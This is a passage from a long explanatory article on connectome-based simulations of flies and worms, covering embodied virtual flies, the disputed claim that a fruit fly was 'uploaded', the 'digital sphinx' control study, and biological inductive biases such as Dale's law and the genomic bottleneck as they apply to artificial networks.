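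The theory is encouraging for circuits with a simple job. A compass has to represent only one angle, so its activity should have few dimensions. An animal's whole brain, producing many behaviours at once, would probably need many more recordings. The student also follows the same equations as the teacher and has a connectome without errors, advantages that a modeller lacks. Errors are a serious problem for the current fly maps. According to the title of a 2026 study of the same compass circuit, *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome and break trained circuit models*.

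The closest thing to a test of the theory in a real animal comes from the worm. The model that captured the worm's responses to stimulation could also use the activity of some neurons to predict the activity of others, whose recordings the team had withheld.

### Measuring instead of inferring

Some researchers prefer to measure the missing values. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) does this for the neurons that control whether a worm crawls forwards or backwards. It takes the structure from the connectome and the neurons' properties from whole-brain imaging and electrical recordings of single cells. The simulation switches between forward and backward activity seemingly at random, as real worms do. Measuring these properties is feasible in a worm, where the circuit is small, but much harder in a fly, which has thousands of cell types.

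In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues propose activating fly neurons at random with light, recording the responses, and using a statistical model to estimate how strongly each neuron affects the others. The connectome would make this more efficient by indicating where to expect an effect. A more ambitious idea is to label molecules in the same tissue that the microscope images. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) proposes software that would use such images to estimate the strength and speed of each connection directly. Researchers could then test whether a simulation predicts the effects of new interventions without first being fitted to the circuit's activity.

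Independent measurements can also overturn conclusions that looked secure. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) examines a model of the mushroom body, the fly's learning centre. The real wiring performed better than altered versions, both when all of them shared the same neuron properties and when the properties were tuned separately for each version. It performed worse than the altered versions once the properties had to agree with independent data. With the mix of neuron subtypes that imaging suggests, the model with the real wiring failed to learn at all.

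## Does a lifelike virtual animal show that the simulation is right?

Lifelike behaviour in a virtual fly may come from any of its many parts besides the connectome. To check a simulated brain, researchers can connect it to a simulated body and see whether it moves like a fly. This is quicker than measuring a real fly's neurons type by type, which takes years, and anybody can judge the result. In 2026 virtual flies walked, fed, groomed themselves and attempted video games, and one company announced that it had uploaded a fly.

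### Two bodies for a virtual fly

Most of these projects use one of two open-source bodies. Both run in MuJoCo, a program that computes joint movement, forces and contact with the ground. NeuroMechFly, from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, has 87 independent joints and takes its shape from an X-ray scan of a real fly. Its second version adds simulated vision and smell. The other, flybody, from the Janelia Research Campus and Google DeepMind, can walk and fly because it simulates the grip of the feet and the air forces on beating wings.

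Both virtual bodies, flybody and NeuroMechFly, could walk realistically before anyone connected a fly's wiring to them. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes an ordinary artificial network, trained on the movements of real flies, that makes flybody walk at different speeds, fly along complicated paths and steer by sight. NeuroMechFly has its own walking controllers, which don't need a connectome either.

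### What does the brain do in the Eon fly?

Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate whole brains, released a video of its virtual fly in March 2026. The fly follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats. A cloud of flickering dots beside the fly represents its brain.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a virtual fly that combines Shiu and colleagues' spiking model of FlyWire as the brain, Lappalainen and colleagues' trained network as the visual system, and NeuroMechFly as the body. All three had already been published, so the new part is the link between them.

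The brain model and the virtual body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. When a virtual leg touches sugar, for example, the program makes the matching sensory neurons fire. It runs the brain model for 15 ms, then converts the activity of a few chosen neurons into commands for the body. The body then moves for 15 ms, which changes what the fly senses. Eon concedes that exchanging information every 15 ms may be too slow for some behaviours.

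Two descending neurons, DNa01 and DNa02, steer the virtual fly. Another, oDN1, sets its forward speed, and a few more start grooming. Feeding depends on MN9, the proboscis motor neuron from Shiu and colleagues' sugar experiments. Eon Systems notes that a real fly's descending neurons recruit one another and work in groups, so its interface is much simpler than the real fly's.

These neurons adjust controllers that can already produce walking or grooming, rather than moving the legs directly. Eon used slightly modified versions of NeuroMechFly's walking controllers, which were trained by imitation learning, a method that adjusts a network until it reproduces the recorded movements of real animals. In a living fly, the nerve cord turns the brain's commands into steps, but FlyWire maps only the brain. The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* estimates that about 15,000 nerve-cord neurons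 are missing from the model. Eon compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine, which is a reasonable way to predict the path but cannot test a theory of how the engine works.

Vision has even less effect on what the fly does. The program copies the visual network's activity into the corresponding neurons of the spiking model, and the video shows this activity prominently, but Eon Systems itself calls it somewhat "decorative". In the brain model, neurons that detect an approaching object excite escape neurons, but the body had no escape behaviour for them to trigger.

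The connectome therefore only chooses between a few ready-made behaviours. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could do the same by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. This is a fair criticism of the video but slightly unfair to the brain model, because Shiu and colleagues had already shown in 2024, using a shuffled control, that the route from sugar to feeding depends on the wiring. They showed this without a body, and adding one did not strengthen the evidence.

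### "We've uploaded a fruit fly"

Eon's chief executive, Andregg, described the project very differently from its engineers. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) announced "91% behavior accuracy" using only the connections, their synapse counts, their signs and leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder, called the result the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. Eon published its technical account two days after Andregg's announcement.

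| Public claim | Eon's technical account |
|---|---|
| Eon has uploaded a fruit fly | The model has a small subset of a fly's senses and a handful of its behaviours |
| Four ingredients are enough | The result does not prove that structure alone is sufficient, and a wider range of behaviour will probably need learning and more recordings |
| Signals travel from the senses through the complete connectome to the body | Engineers chose by hand how a few neurons affect the body, and vision has little influence |
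| The simulation is a whole-brain emulation | Hunger, hormones, learning and most differences between neurons are missing |

The 91% figure matches the share of checkable predictions that Shiu and colleagues' model got right in 2024, so it probably doesn't measure the virtual fly. If that is the source, the figure applies to a model of a brain without a body, and mostly to predictions about how particular cell types affect feeding and grooming.

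An upload, or whole-brain emulation, would have to meet a much higher standard, reproducing the brain's workings closely enough to behave as the original would in untested situations. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* compares this to software that reproduces the logic of an old games console, so that every game runs as it did on the original machine. A weather simulation, by contrast, uses approximations that eventually make it diverge from the real weather. Andregg told The Verge that uploading has levels. The essay replies that, if so, Shiu and colleagues' original model was already a partial upload before Eon worked on it.

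Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, largely accepts the criticism. He told The Transmitter in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the fly is not a full copy and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. "Embodied model" is accurate, but outsiders could not check any stronger claim in March because Eon had published the code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body, as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out. In response, Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* called for agreed definitions and success criteria.

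### Can the fly playing Doom see the game?

MaleCNS includes the nerve cord that Eon's fly lacked. Within days of the *Cell* paper in September 2026, hobbyists had connected it to video games, cars and a bitcoin account. AI coding tools made this easy, and few developers claimed to be doing science. In a New York Times report republished by Business Standard as *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), one developer said the aim was to find the dumbest thing they could make a fly do. He had taught his to parallel park after hundreds of failed attempts.

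Doomfly, by the software engineer Alex Wormuth, is one of the more ambitious projects of this kind. It converts each frame of the shooting game *Doom* into input for 3,335 photoreceptors that respond to brightness and 811 that respond to colour, then turns the network's activity into turning, moving and firing. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, which changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections to one output neuron of the mushroom body, according to PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*. This imitates how real flies learn from punishment. But Wormuth warns that there is no evidence that the model learns to survive longer, and an earlier version failed tests of simple conditioning. Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026) reports that Doomfly was still dying after thousands of rounds.

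One likely reason is that little visual information reaches the central brain. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) documents another hobby project, which runs MaleCNS with Shiu and colleagues' equations. Its developer measured how far a visual signal travels. The first cells after the photoreceptors responded, but the signal died out at the next stage. Real cells in these layers signal with smooth voltage changes, whereas the simulation treats them as spiking neurons. The neurons that carry visual information into the central brain fired 0.9 times a second regardless of the camera image.

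Doomfly tries to get around this by adding a steady 12 mV to the first layer after the photoreceptors. In Shiu and colleagues' equations, a constant input of 12 mV takes a neuron from rest to its 7 mV threshold in

$$T\ln\frac{12}{12-7} = 20\ln 2.4 \approx 17.5 \text{ ms.}$$

Adding the 2.2 ms refractory period gives about 50 spikes a second without visual input. Even then, the neurons that Doomfly's developer had hoped to use as natural outputs stayed silent when the model received images.

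*Fly Rig Anatomy* bypasses the early visual system. An ordinary computer-vision program measures motion in the camera image and sends the result straight to T4 and T5, the fly's motion detectors, and to cells that detect approaching objects. The wiring downstream of these cells produced sensible responses. Motion in one direction made the left DNa02 neuron fire 26 times a second and the right one only twice. An approaching shape made the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers escape, fire 132 times a second.

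The same project found a serious fault in the simulated centres for smell and learning. About 410 cells there switched on after almost any strong stimulus and then fired 400 times a second without stopping, close to the limit of about 450 set by the refractory period. Minnick and colleagues had seen similar runaway activity when they gave BANC an odour, so the problem probably lies in the shared equations rather than in the hobbyist's code.

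Other demonstrations depend even less on what the fly perceives. In *Beat Saber*, a player slices blocks in time to music. Mineault reports that the fly's developer had overtrained the model on one song, that it failed on others, and that it made little use of its visual input. A player that has memorised a song's timing doesn't need to see the blocks. In *Super Mario 64*, the fly jumped repeatedly into a wall. In the *Minecraft* version, the network's activity only steers a flying insect around the game's world. Mineault's broader finding, that trained controllers produced much of the behaviour in several projects, doesn't apply equally to Doomfly, which has a biologically motivated learning rule but no evidence that the rule works.

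### A worm's brain in a fly's body

The failure of hobby projects at *Doom* doesn't show whether success would have been evidence that the simulation was right. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The digital sphinx* by building a deliberately mismatched virtual animal. They gave flybody the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a legless worm with 302 neurons, fewer than the number of motor neurons a fly uses for its legs alone.

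The team simulated the worm's neurons with smoothly varying activity because most of them don't spike. The weights were synapse counts, with signs that depended on the sending neuron's transmitter, and the team didn't train any of them.

The fly's body produces 148 readings of its leg and body angles and how fast they are changing. The program rescaled these readings and fed random mixtures of them into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, so a neuron that detects chemicals in a worm might receive a mix of knee angles and body tilt. The team didn't train this mapping either.

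All the learning took place in an artificial network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs. The network compressed its input to 16 numbers and expanded them into turning forces for 42 actuators, the simulated motors in the six legs. The team trained it to make the joints follow the paths recorded from real walking flies. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

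The result walked like a fly, with realistic joint angles and coordination between the legs. The activity of the worm's neurons also rose and fell rhythmically, which an observer might have mistaken for evidence of a walking circuit. Brunton and colleagues attribute this rhythm to the body, because the stepping legs sent rhythmic signals back into the connectome.

They argue that the connectome acted as a reservoir, and that random connections would have worked just as well. With a flexible enough decoder, training can compensate for a brain model that is completely wrong. They add that a model with an accurate brain and body is still meaningless if the connection between them is unrealistic, and that training the connectome's own weights would make the problem worse.

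In both the sphinx and Eon's fly, the ability to walk comes from a trained part outside the connectome. The sphinx's decoder learned to walk with the worm's brain attached, while Eon describes hand-chosen links to controllers that already worked. Srinivas Turaga, a Janelia group leader who works on connectome-based models, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly the way Eon did might also produce a walking fly.

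### Was the sphinx really meaningless?

*eLife* published *The digital sphinx* in August 2026 with three public reviews. The editors called the evidence for its basic claim solid, but the reviewers thought the paper went too far in some places and not far enough in others.

The most serious objection is that Brunton and colleagues say a random network would do as well as the worm's connectome but never tested one. One reviewer asked them to replace the connectome with a random network, a shuffled connectome or some other simple system with changing activity. Until somebody runs such a test, the result shows that a worm's wiring is good enough for fly walking, but not that the wiring is irrelevant.

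Two reviewers also doubted that the model is as absurd as it looks. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so their nervous system can generate rhythms, and training may have found a real one and used it to drive the legs. The team instead attributes the rhythm to the legs themselves. To help decide between these explanations, researchers could cut the signals from the body and check whether the worm's neurons keep their rhythm. Walking may also be an easy case. A worm's connectome might do much worse at navigating by sight, in which case the lesson would apply mainly to repetitive movements.

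Academic groups also use reinforcement learning to fill in unknown parts of virtual animals, and the reviewer argued that they deserve the same scrutiny as Eon. So does any model with many fitted values, however researchers fit them. The reviewer added that reproducing a short stretch of walking may be a simple task that provides little evidence about the brain, even when the model is made entirely from biological data.

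These objections limit what we can conclude from the sphinx about worms and random networks, but lifelike behaviour still doesn't prove that a simulation is right. Even if the worm connectome supplied a real rhythm, the model walked like a fly without having a fly's brain. The third reviewer asked what should happen when the error is less obvious. If the team had used a fly's connectome with the correct sensory wiring, could they have told from the trained model itself whether it was meaningful?

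### Looking inside the model

One way to test the simulation is to make the interface more realistic, then compare the model's neural activity, as well as its leg movements, with that of living flies. The sphinx's decoder could use any motor neuron to move any joint. If each motor neuron drove only its own muscle, the wrong activity should produce the wrong movement. *Fly Rig Anatomy* counts 384 leg motor neurons in MaleCNS, so realistic walking would require many neurons to act in the right order. Brunton and colleagues warn that researchers have yet to identify exactly what thousands of the fly's sensory and motor neurons connect to, and that the muscles in current virtual bodies are unrealistic.

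Comparing internal activity is a stricter test than comparing movements because very different activity can produce the same behaviour. Among Lappalainen and colleagues' 50 motion models, some had similar task scores even though their T4 neurons preferred opposite directions. A recording from one cell type revealed this difference, which a video of a virtual fly would not have shown.

Researchers are much better at making lifelike models than at learning from them. Data & Society's *Simulated Flies* (2026) follows a computational biologist, given the pseudonym Rachel, who trains artificial networks to predict what a fly will do next. She rated her confidence, out of 100, that her field knows how to do each part of the work: 95 for collecting the data, 50 for training a model that behaves like a fly, 10 for finding out what the model gets right, and 5 for designing experiments from it. Her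 scores are one scientist's impression, but they fit the events of 2026.

### Tests for a virtual animal

A virtual animal needs to pass at least these tests before its behaviour counts as evidence about a brain:

1. **Predict neural activity that nobody used to build it.** The recordings should come from neurons, animals or behaviours left out of the fitting, and the model should beat simple guesses. Rachel's work shows why the second condition matters: a model of behaviour can get 99% of the signal right by predicting that the next video frame will be the same as the last.

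2. **Predict the effects of interventions.** Researchers should silence or activate a neuron in the model, write down what happens, and then do the same in a living fly. Pugliese and colleagues did this when their simulation predicted that DNb08 would make the legs move rhythmically. The prediction should also work for internal signals. If a model seems to rely on the distance to another fly, changing that signal should change its behaviour, and changing the distance should have a similar effect on a real fly.

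3. **Fail when the wiring is wrong.** The team should replace the connectome with a shuffled one, a random one and perhaps a worm's, and retrain the interface each time with the same effort. If the replacements do as well, the behaviour is no evidence for the original wiring. Jin and colleagues compared their walking fly with rewired and random networks for this reason. Passing this test isn't enough by itself, since the real mushroom-body wiring beat altered versions only until the model's neurons had to match independent measurements.

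## What inductive biases does biology supply?

If a measured wiring diagram helps an artificial network learn, it does so by supplying an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner favour some solutions over others before it sees any data. Biology supplies several such biases, and most can be used without a connectome.

### Why does every learner need one?

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, gives a small example: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Most people say 10, because the $n$th number seems to be $2n$. But another rule fits equally well:

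$$2n + \tfrac{4}{3}(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)$$

The added product is zero for each of the first four numbers. For the fifth it is 24, so the rule gives $10 + \tfrac{4}{3} \times 24 = 42$. Replacing $\tfrac{4}{3}$ with another fraction can make the next number anything you like. All these rules fit the first four numbers, so a learner that answers 10 must have a reason beyond the data. According to *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias in 1980 as any such reason and proved that a learner without one can't do better than memorising its examples.

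The "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s show that a bias that helps a learner on some problems must hurt it on others. Suppose a learner must label three new pictures as "cat" or "not cat". If all eight possible sets of labels are equally likely, any method of guessing gets half the labels right on average, so a method that does better than half on some sets must do worse on others.

A wrong bias can do more damage than a shortage of data. Suppose a learner can only fit straight lines and is given the first four squares, 1, 4, 9 and 16. The best-fitting line is $5n - 5$, which predicts 20 for the fifth square instead of 25, and 45 for the tenth instead of 100. More examples would change the line but could not make it fit, because the squares lie on a curve.

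*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) therefore recommends soft biases, which make some solutions less likely without ruling them out. A learner could allow complicated curves but add a penalty for every higher power of $n$. It would still answer 10 to the first puzzle, and it could also learn the squares. In Wilson's tests on three problems, a flexible curve with this kind of penalty did at least as well as a simple curve and an unpenalised flexible one, regardless of the amount of data. A connectome used as a fixed wiring diagram is a hard bias, because a connection the fly lacks stays at zero whatever the data.

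It is also unclear how specialised a bias needs to be. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that no free lunch theorems matter little in practice, because they average over all possible datasets, nearly all of which are patternless noise. Real data have regularities, so a general preference for simple patterns works across many fields. They rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and trained networks designed for vision on them. The images had no spatial structure, but the networks still learned well enough for the researchers to prove limits on their errors. A bias borrowed from biology therefore has to improve on the general preference for simplicity that ordinary networks already have.

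### Sparse wiring, cell types and columns

Fewer than one in a thousand of the possible connections in MaleCNS exist. The nearest counterpart in machine learning is pruning, in which engineers delete a trained network's least useful weights. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) reports that they can often remove 90% of the weights with little loss of accuracy. But engineers usually prune after training has shown which weights matter, so this is stronger evidence that a sparse network can perform well than that starting sparse helps it learn. For more direct evidence, *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues, 2026) cites sparse recurrent networks that learned cognitive tasks faster, and from less data, than fully connected ones. Those networks also had a spatial layout, which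 may explain part of the improvement.

Cell types supply a second bias. If all neurons of a type behave alike, a model can use the same few parameters for thousands of cells. Engineers call this parameter sharing. The best-known example is the convolutional network, which applies one small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image, so an edge detector learned in one corner works everywhere else.

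The repeated columns of the fly's eye have much the same design, and Mineault compares them to a convolutional network built specially for flight. The repetition is regular enough to suggest what unstudied neurons do. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) examined three cell types called Dm3, whose responses nobody had recorded. A typical Dm3 cell gets strong input from three columns in a line, which runs along a different axis of the eye's hexagonal grid for each type. Seung predicts that each type responds to lines along its own axis.

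The motion pathway that Lappalainen and colleagues modelled shows how much these biases save. With 45,669 neurons, the number of possible connections is

$$45{,}669^2 \approx 2.09 \text{ billion}.$$

Because the wiring is sparse, the model includes only 1,513,231 of the possible connections between neurons, or about 0.07%. The columns repeat, so the model needs only 2,355 different synapse counts, each used about 640 times on average. Sharing parameters by cell type leaves 734 values for training to find. Together with the 2,355 counts and 604 signs, one for each pair of connected types, that makes 3,693 numbers, which set the strength of all 1.5 million connections and the properties of every neuron. Part of this saving depends on the assumption that the columns are identical, although real ones vary slightly.

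Convolution is the strongest evidence that a biological bias can help AI. Researchers based it partly on the visual cortex, and it transformed computer vision, but sufficient training can partly replace it. Wilson reports that vision transformers, which lack built-in convolution, can learn to treat shifted images more consistently than convolutional networks do. Lappalainen and colleagues also did not expect the fly's version of convolution to beat an engineer's. They trained ordinary convolutional networks, with 414,666 free parameters each, to estimate the lowest error their fly models could be expected to reach.

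### Dale's law

The signs in a connectome matrix follow Dale's law, or Dale's principle, under which a neuron either excites all its partners or inhibits all of them. An average neuron in MaleCNS has about 153 outputs, so Dale's law reduces its possible patterns of plus and minus signs from $2^{153}$ to two.

This looks like a restriction with no benefit, and early attempts to impose it mostly made networks harder to train. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, blame two features of those attempts. The researchers had fixed each neuron's sign before training, and they had often chosen starting weights that made activity unstable. Wang and colleagues instead write the weights as

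$$W = \max(0, W_0)\, D,$$

where the first factor contains no negative numbers and $D$ gives each neuron a sign. Training can change both. During training a neuron's sign can take values between −1 and +1, which lets gradient descent move it gradually from one to the other.

On 20 small tasks that test memory and decision-making, the new network matched an ordinary recurrent network and beat earlier networks that obeyed Dale's law. It did better than the ordinary network when the researchers trained it on four tasks in rotation, because it forgot less of the earlier tasks. It also earned higher rewards in two standard control problems, landing a spacecraft and making a simulated cheetah run. In a task that required choosing the stronger of two noisy signals, its neurons formed two groups, each of which excited its own members and inhibited the other. Neuroscientists have long used that circuit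 to model how animals make such choices.

These results suggest that Dale's law can help small recurrent networks, but the version that worked is less biologically realistic than the ones that failed because it learned the neurons' signs. Fly neurons don't normally switch between exciting and inhibiting while the animal learns. The learned signs could be compared to what evolution set and the learned strengths to what the animal learned, though Wang and colleagues trained both together. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) points out that most networks of this kind also obey the law only when computing an answer. They still learn by backpropagation, whose error signals would break the law if neurons had to carry them.

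### Different speeds and short wires

Neurons differ in how quickly they respond and forget. This can help a network keep track of time. Suppose a pulse of unknown size $A$ arrived $t$ milliseconds ago, and two neurons with time constants of 5 and 20 ms each hold what remains of it. Dividing the first by the second gives

$$\frac{A e^{-t/5}}{A e^{-t/20}} = e^{-0.15t}.$$

The pulse's unknown size cancels when one neuron's value is divided by the other's, so the ratio shows how long ago the pulse arrived. If the values are 0.135 and 0.607, the ratio is about 0.22, which means the pulse arrived 10 ms ago. Two neurons with the same time constant could not distinguish a strong early pulse from a weak recent one.

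In machine learning, the counterpart is to give units different time constants or let training choose them. Lappalainen and colleagues started every cell type with a time constant of 50 ms and let training adjust each one. The motion detectors in their model depend on inhibition that arrives later than excitation, so differences in speed are clearly useful. Merging cell types made the predictions worse, but the merged types had to share synapse strengths as well as time constants, so the experiment doesn't show how much the varied time constants contributed.

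Another bias comes from the cost of wiring. Axons take up space and energy, and brains have many more short connections than long ones. A network can imitate this if engineers give each unit a position and add a penalty to the training error:

$$\lambda \sum_{i,j} |W_{ij}|\, d_{ij}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two units and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the wiring penalty. A weight of 0.5 across 200 micrometres adds the same penalty as a weight of 1 across 100 micrometres. Shakiba and colleagues describe how earlier networks with a similar penalty became sparse and divided into modules while still performing well.

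Their own study used real neuron positions from MICrONS, a project that mapped part of a mouse's visual cortex after recording the activity of many of its neurons. They compared 11 versions of a recurrent network on three decision tasks, training each version 20 times. Real positions worked better than an artificial grid. Starting weights derived from correlations in the mouse's neural activity helped even more, and one of the best versions scored 92%, 87% and 95% on the three tasks.

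The size of these gains is hard to interpret because several of the comparison networks stayed near chance on two tasks. Tasks like these aren't normally so difficult, and the ordinary networks in Wang and colleagues' study learned similar ones. The mouse data may have compensated for a poor training set-up, in which case better-chosen random starting weights might have done the same.

### A compass and a code for smells

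Some circuits have a bias for one particular job. The fly's compass is a physical ring of neurons with one patch of activity, which moves around the ring as the fly turns. In a textbook model, the connection between two neurons depends only on the angle between their positions:

$$W_{ij} = b\cos(\theta_i - \theta_j) - a$$

When $b > a > 0$, neighbouring neurons excite each other and neurons on opposite sides of the ring inhibit each other, so a single patch of activity can persist. (The real circuit uses separate inhibitory cells, in keeping with Dale's law.) When the fly turns, other neurons become active and push the patch to one side. A ring of 16 neurons has 256 possible connections, and the formula sets them all using only $a$ and $b$.

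A ring suits any quantity that wraps around, such as an angle, where 359° and 1° are close together. It would misrepresent distance along a road by placing the far end next to the start. Engineers get a similar benefit more simply by describing an angle with its sine and cosine, so the compass is more useful for understanding flies than as a new component for AI.

A more general idea comes from the mushroom body, the fly's learning centre. Smell signals reach it through about 50 channels, which connect to some 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain. Each cell sums input from only a few channels, chosen more or less at random. Inhibition then silences all but the most active cells, leaving a sparse code for the smell.

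A miniature version has four channels and six cells, one for each pair of channels, and keeps only the two most active cells:

| Smell (strength in channels 1 to 4) | Two highest sums | Cells left active |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 3, 0 | 7 and 5 | 1+3 and 1+2 |
| 4, 2, 3, 0 | 7 and 6 | 1+3 and 1+2 |
| 0, 3, 1, 4 | 7 and 5 | 2+4 and 3+4 |

The first two smells are similar and get the same code, while the third gets a different one. Computer scientists call this kind of coding locality-sensitive hashing, and they use it to find similar items in large collections without comparing every pair. The usual method reduces each item to fewer numbers, whereas the fly expands it into many and keeps only the largest. In 2017 Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha turned the fly's method into an algorithm that found similar images and words more accurately than the usual method did with codes of the same length.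 This is a contribution from fly biology to computing, although to a fairly narrow problem.

### The genomic bottleneck

An animal inherits a genome, and the genome has to produce the wiring. Zador's genomic-bottleneck argument is that a large brain has far too many connections for a genome to list. A human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which holds 2 bits, or 6 billion bits in all. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, and naming one neuron out of $10^{11}$ takes about 37 bits. The full list would therefore need

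$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits},$$

about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. *Lost in translation* allows only one bit per synapse, and the genome is still some 17,000 times too small.

The same calculation gives very different results for smaller animals:

| Animal | Capacity of the genome | Needed to specify the wiring |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 200 million bits | About 91,000 bits |
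| Fruit fly | About 360 million bits | About 440 million bits |
| Human | 6 billion bits | $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits |

The worm's figure, from Shuvaev and colleagues, allows one bit for every possible pair of neurons. For the fly, listing the 25.6 million edges in MaleCNS takes about 444 million bits, at the 17.35 bits needed to name one of its neurons. A genome of roughly 180 million base pairs holds about 360 million bits, at two bits per base pair. These two numbers are close enough that a more compact list might just fit. But the genome must also encode the rest of the fly, and the repeated columns in the fly's eye are what one would expect if the genome used wiring rules instead of a list.

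A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can describe a grid of any size. Zador argues that a small genome may even be an advantage, because it has room only for general patterns, not accidental detail.

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested this with two artificial networks. A large network does the task, and a much smaller one, the "genome", generates the large one's weights. The small network takes labels for two neurons and outputs the strength of their connection. The team trained the large network briefly, adjusted the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, rebuilt the large network from it, and repeated this hundreds of times.

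A genome of 1,973 values generated a network of 636,010 values for recognising handwritten digits, a 322-fold compression. The generated network scored 94% before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a fully trained one. A genome of 613 values gave 79%. Shuffling the generated weights reduced the score to chance, so the genome had stored more than a good range of starting weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten categories, a network compressed 92-fold started at 76%, compared with 89% after full training.

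Compression improved the generated network's initial performance on the photographs but did not make it learn faster. The network improved along the same curve as one that had started from random weights, though Zador had suggested that the bottleneck could lead to networks that learn rapidly. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, do conclude that evolution speeds up learning, so the effect may depend on how researchers imitate evolution.

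Other experiments also support compact rules. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) cites work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who evolved only the probabilities of connections between cell types. Their spiking networks could compute and control movement without learning. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built a network from copies of one module and had a second, small network generate the links between them. Their memory tasks required a new module for each extra item. Training the links directly would add 6,400 values for each new 80-neuron module, but the small network hardly grew. Among networks made from smaller modules, those with generated links also tolerated random weight changes better than those with directly trained links.

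### Are these the right biases for AI?

The main objection to borrowing evolution's rules is that they evolved to solve animals' problems. A fly needs to find food, avoid predators and mate, and its ancestors were never selected for skill at language or mathematics. Zador himself writes that selection pushes animals to learn only what they need to survive, and by the no-free-lunch argument, a bias that suits those needs can be wrong for other problems.

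Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments show this on a small scale. A genome fitted to handwritten digits slightly slowed a network's learning to recognise clothing, but the genome fitted to photographs helped with pictures of house numbers. When the researchers transferred only part of the network, the first two layers helped, while the last two made learning slower than a random start. Early layers detect simple features that many images share, so biology's most transferable biases may be those for early stages of perception.

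Compression also helped when a familiar task changed. In the simulated cheetah problem, ordinary networks often learned to slide along on their backs or tumble forwards because these movements earned plenty of reward. Networks built from a genome ran normally and adapted much faster when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger. This is good evidence that simple wiring rules can discourage brittle strategies, although the changed task still involved running.

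Zador answers the objection by arguing that people want AI to do what humans do, and that only a machine built like a brain can do it. He points out that an aeroplane outflies a bird but can't dive into the sea to catch a fish. His argument is weaker now, because in 2019 he listed language and reasoning among the abilities that artificial networks lacked, and both are now handled by transformers, whose design draws little on the wiring of any brain.

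### Copying a principle or copying a wiring diagram

Biology's clearest successes in AI came from copying principles rather than specific connections. The inventors of convolutional networks used repeated local detectors without reproducing any animal's connections. Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha chose their algorithm's connections at random, so it needs no connectome. Engineers can also apply a principle to a network of any size, and soften or drop it where it doesn't fit.

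A wiring diagram has a fixed number of neurons, and their inputs originally carried particular signals, such as the taste of sugar. It also contains accidents, probably including many of the larva's weakest connections, most of which had no match on the other side of the brain. A network that copies the diagram copies these accidents along with anything evolution selected.

Shakiba and colleagues tried to separate the two. They took their starting weights from the mouse and reassigned them, so that the weights no longer matched the positions of the neurons they came from. The networks performed just as well. When they instead replaced the weights with random draws from the same overall distribution, keeping the zeros in place, performance fell. Performance therefore depended on some pattern in the weights beyond their overall distribution, but not on the exact match between neuron and weight.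 If researchers could identify that pattern, they could build it into a network of any size without mouse data.

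## Do networks with measured wiring learn better than rewired ones?

A connectome might help an artificial network learn because of simple features, such as sparse connections or a few very well-connected neurons, that engineers could copy without mapping a brain. To test whether the detailed wiring matters, researchers scramble a connectome while keeping its simpler features, train the original and scrambled networks identically, and compare the results. Three studies did this with fly wiring in 2026. The real wiring did clearly better in two. In the third it made no difference, but the networks had probably learned nothing by the time they were compared.

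### What must a fair control keep the same?

The crudest control is a random graph with the same number of neurons and edges as the connectome. Randomizing MaleCNS this way would give almost every neuron between 115 and 190 outputs, whereas real nervous systems have hubs, neurons with far more connections than most. The walking neuron DNg100, for example, contacts more than 1,400 cells in the nerve cord. If a connectome learns better than a random graph, the hubs alone may be the reason.

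Degree-preserving rewiring keeps the hubs. A program picks two edges and exchanges their targets. Suppose neurons A and B connect to each other, and so do C and D. One swap replaces A→B and C→D with A→D and C→B:

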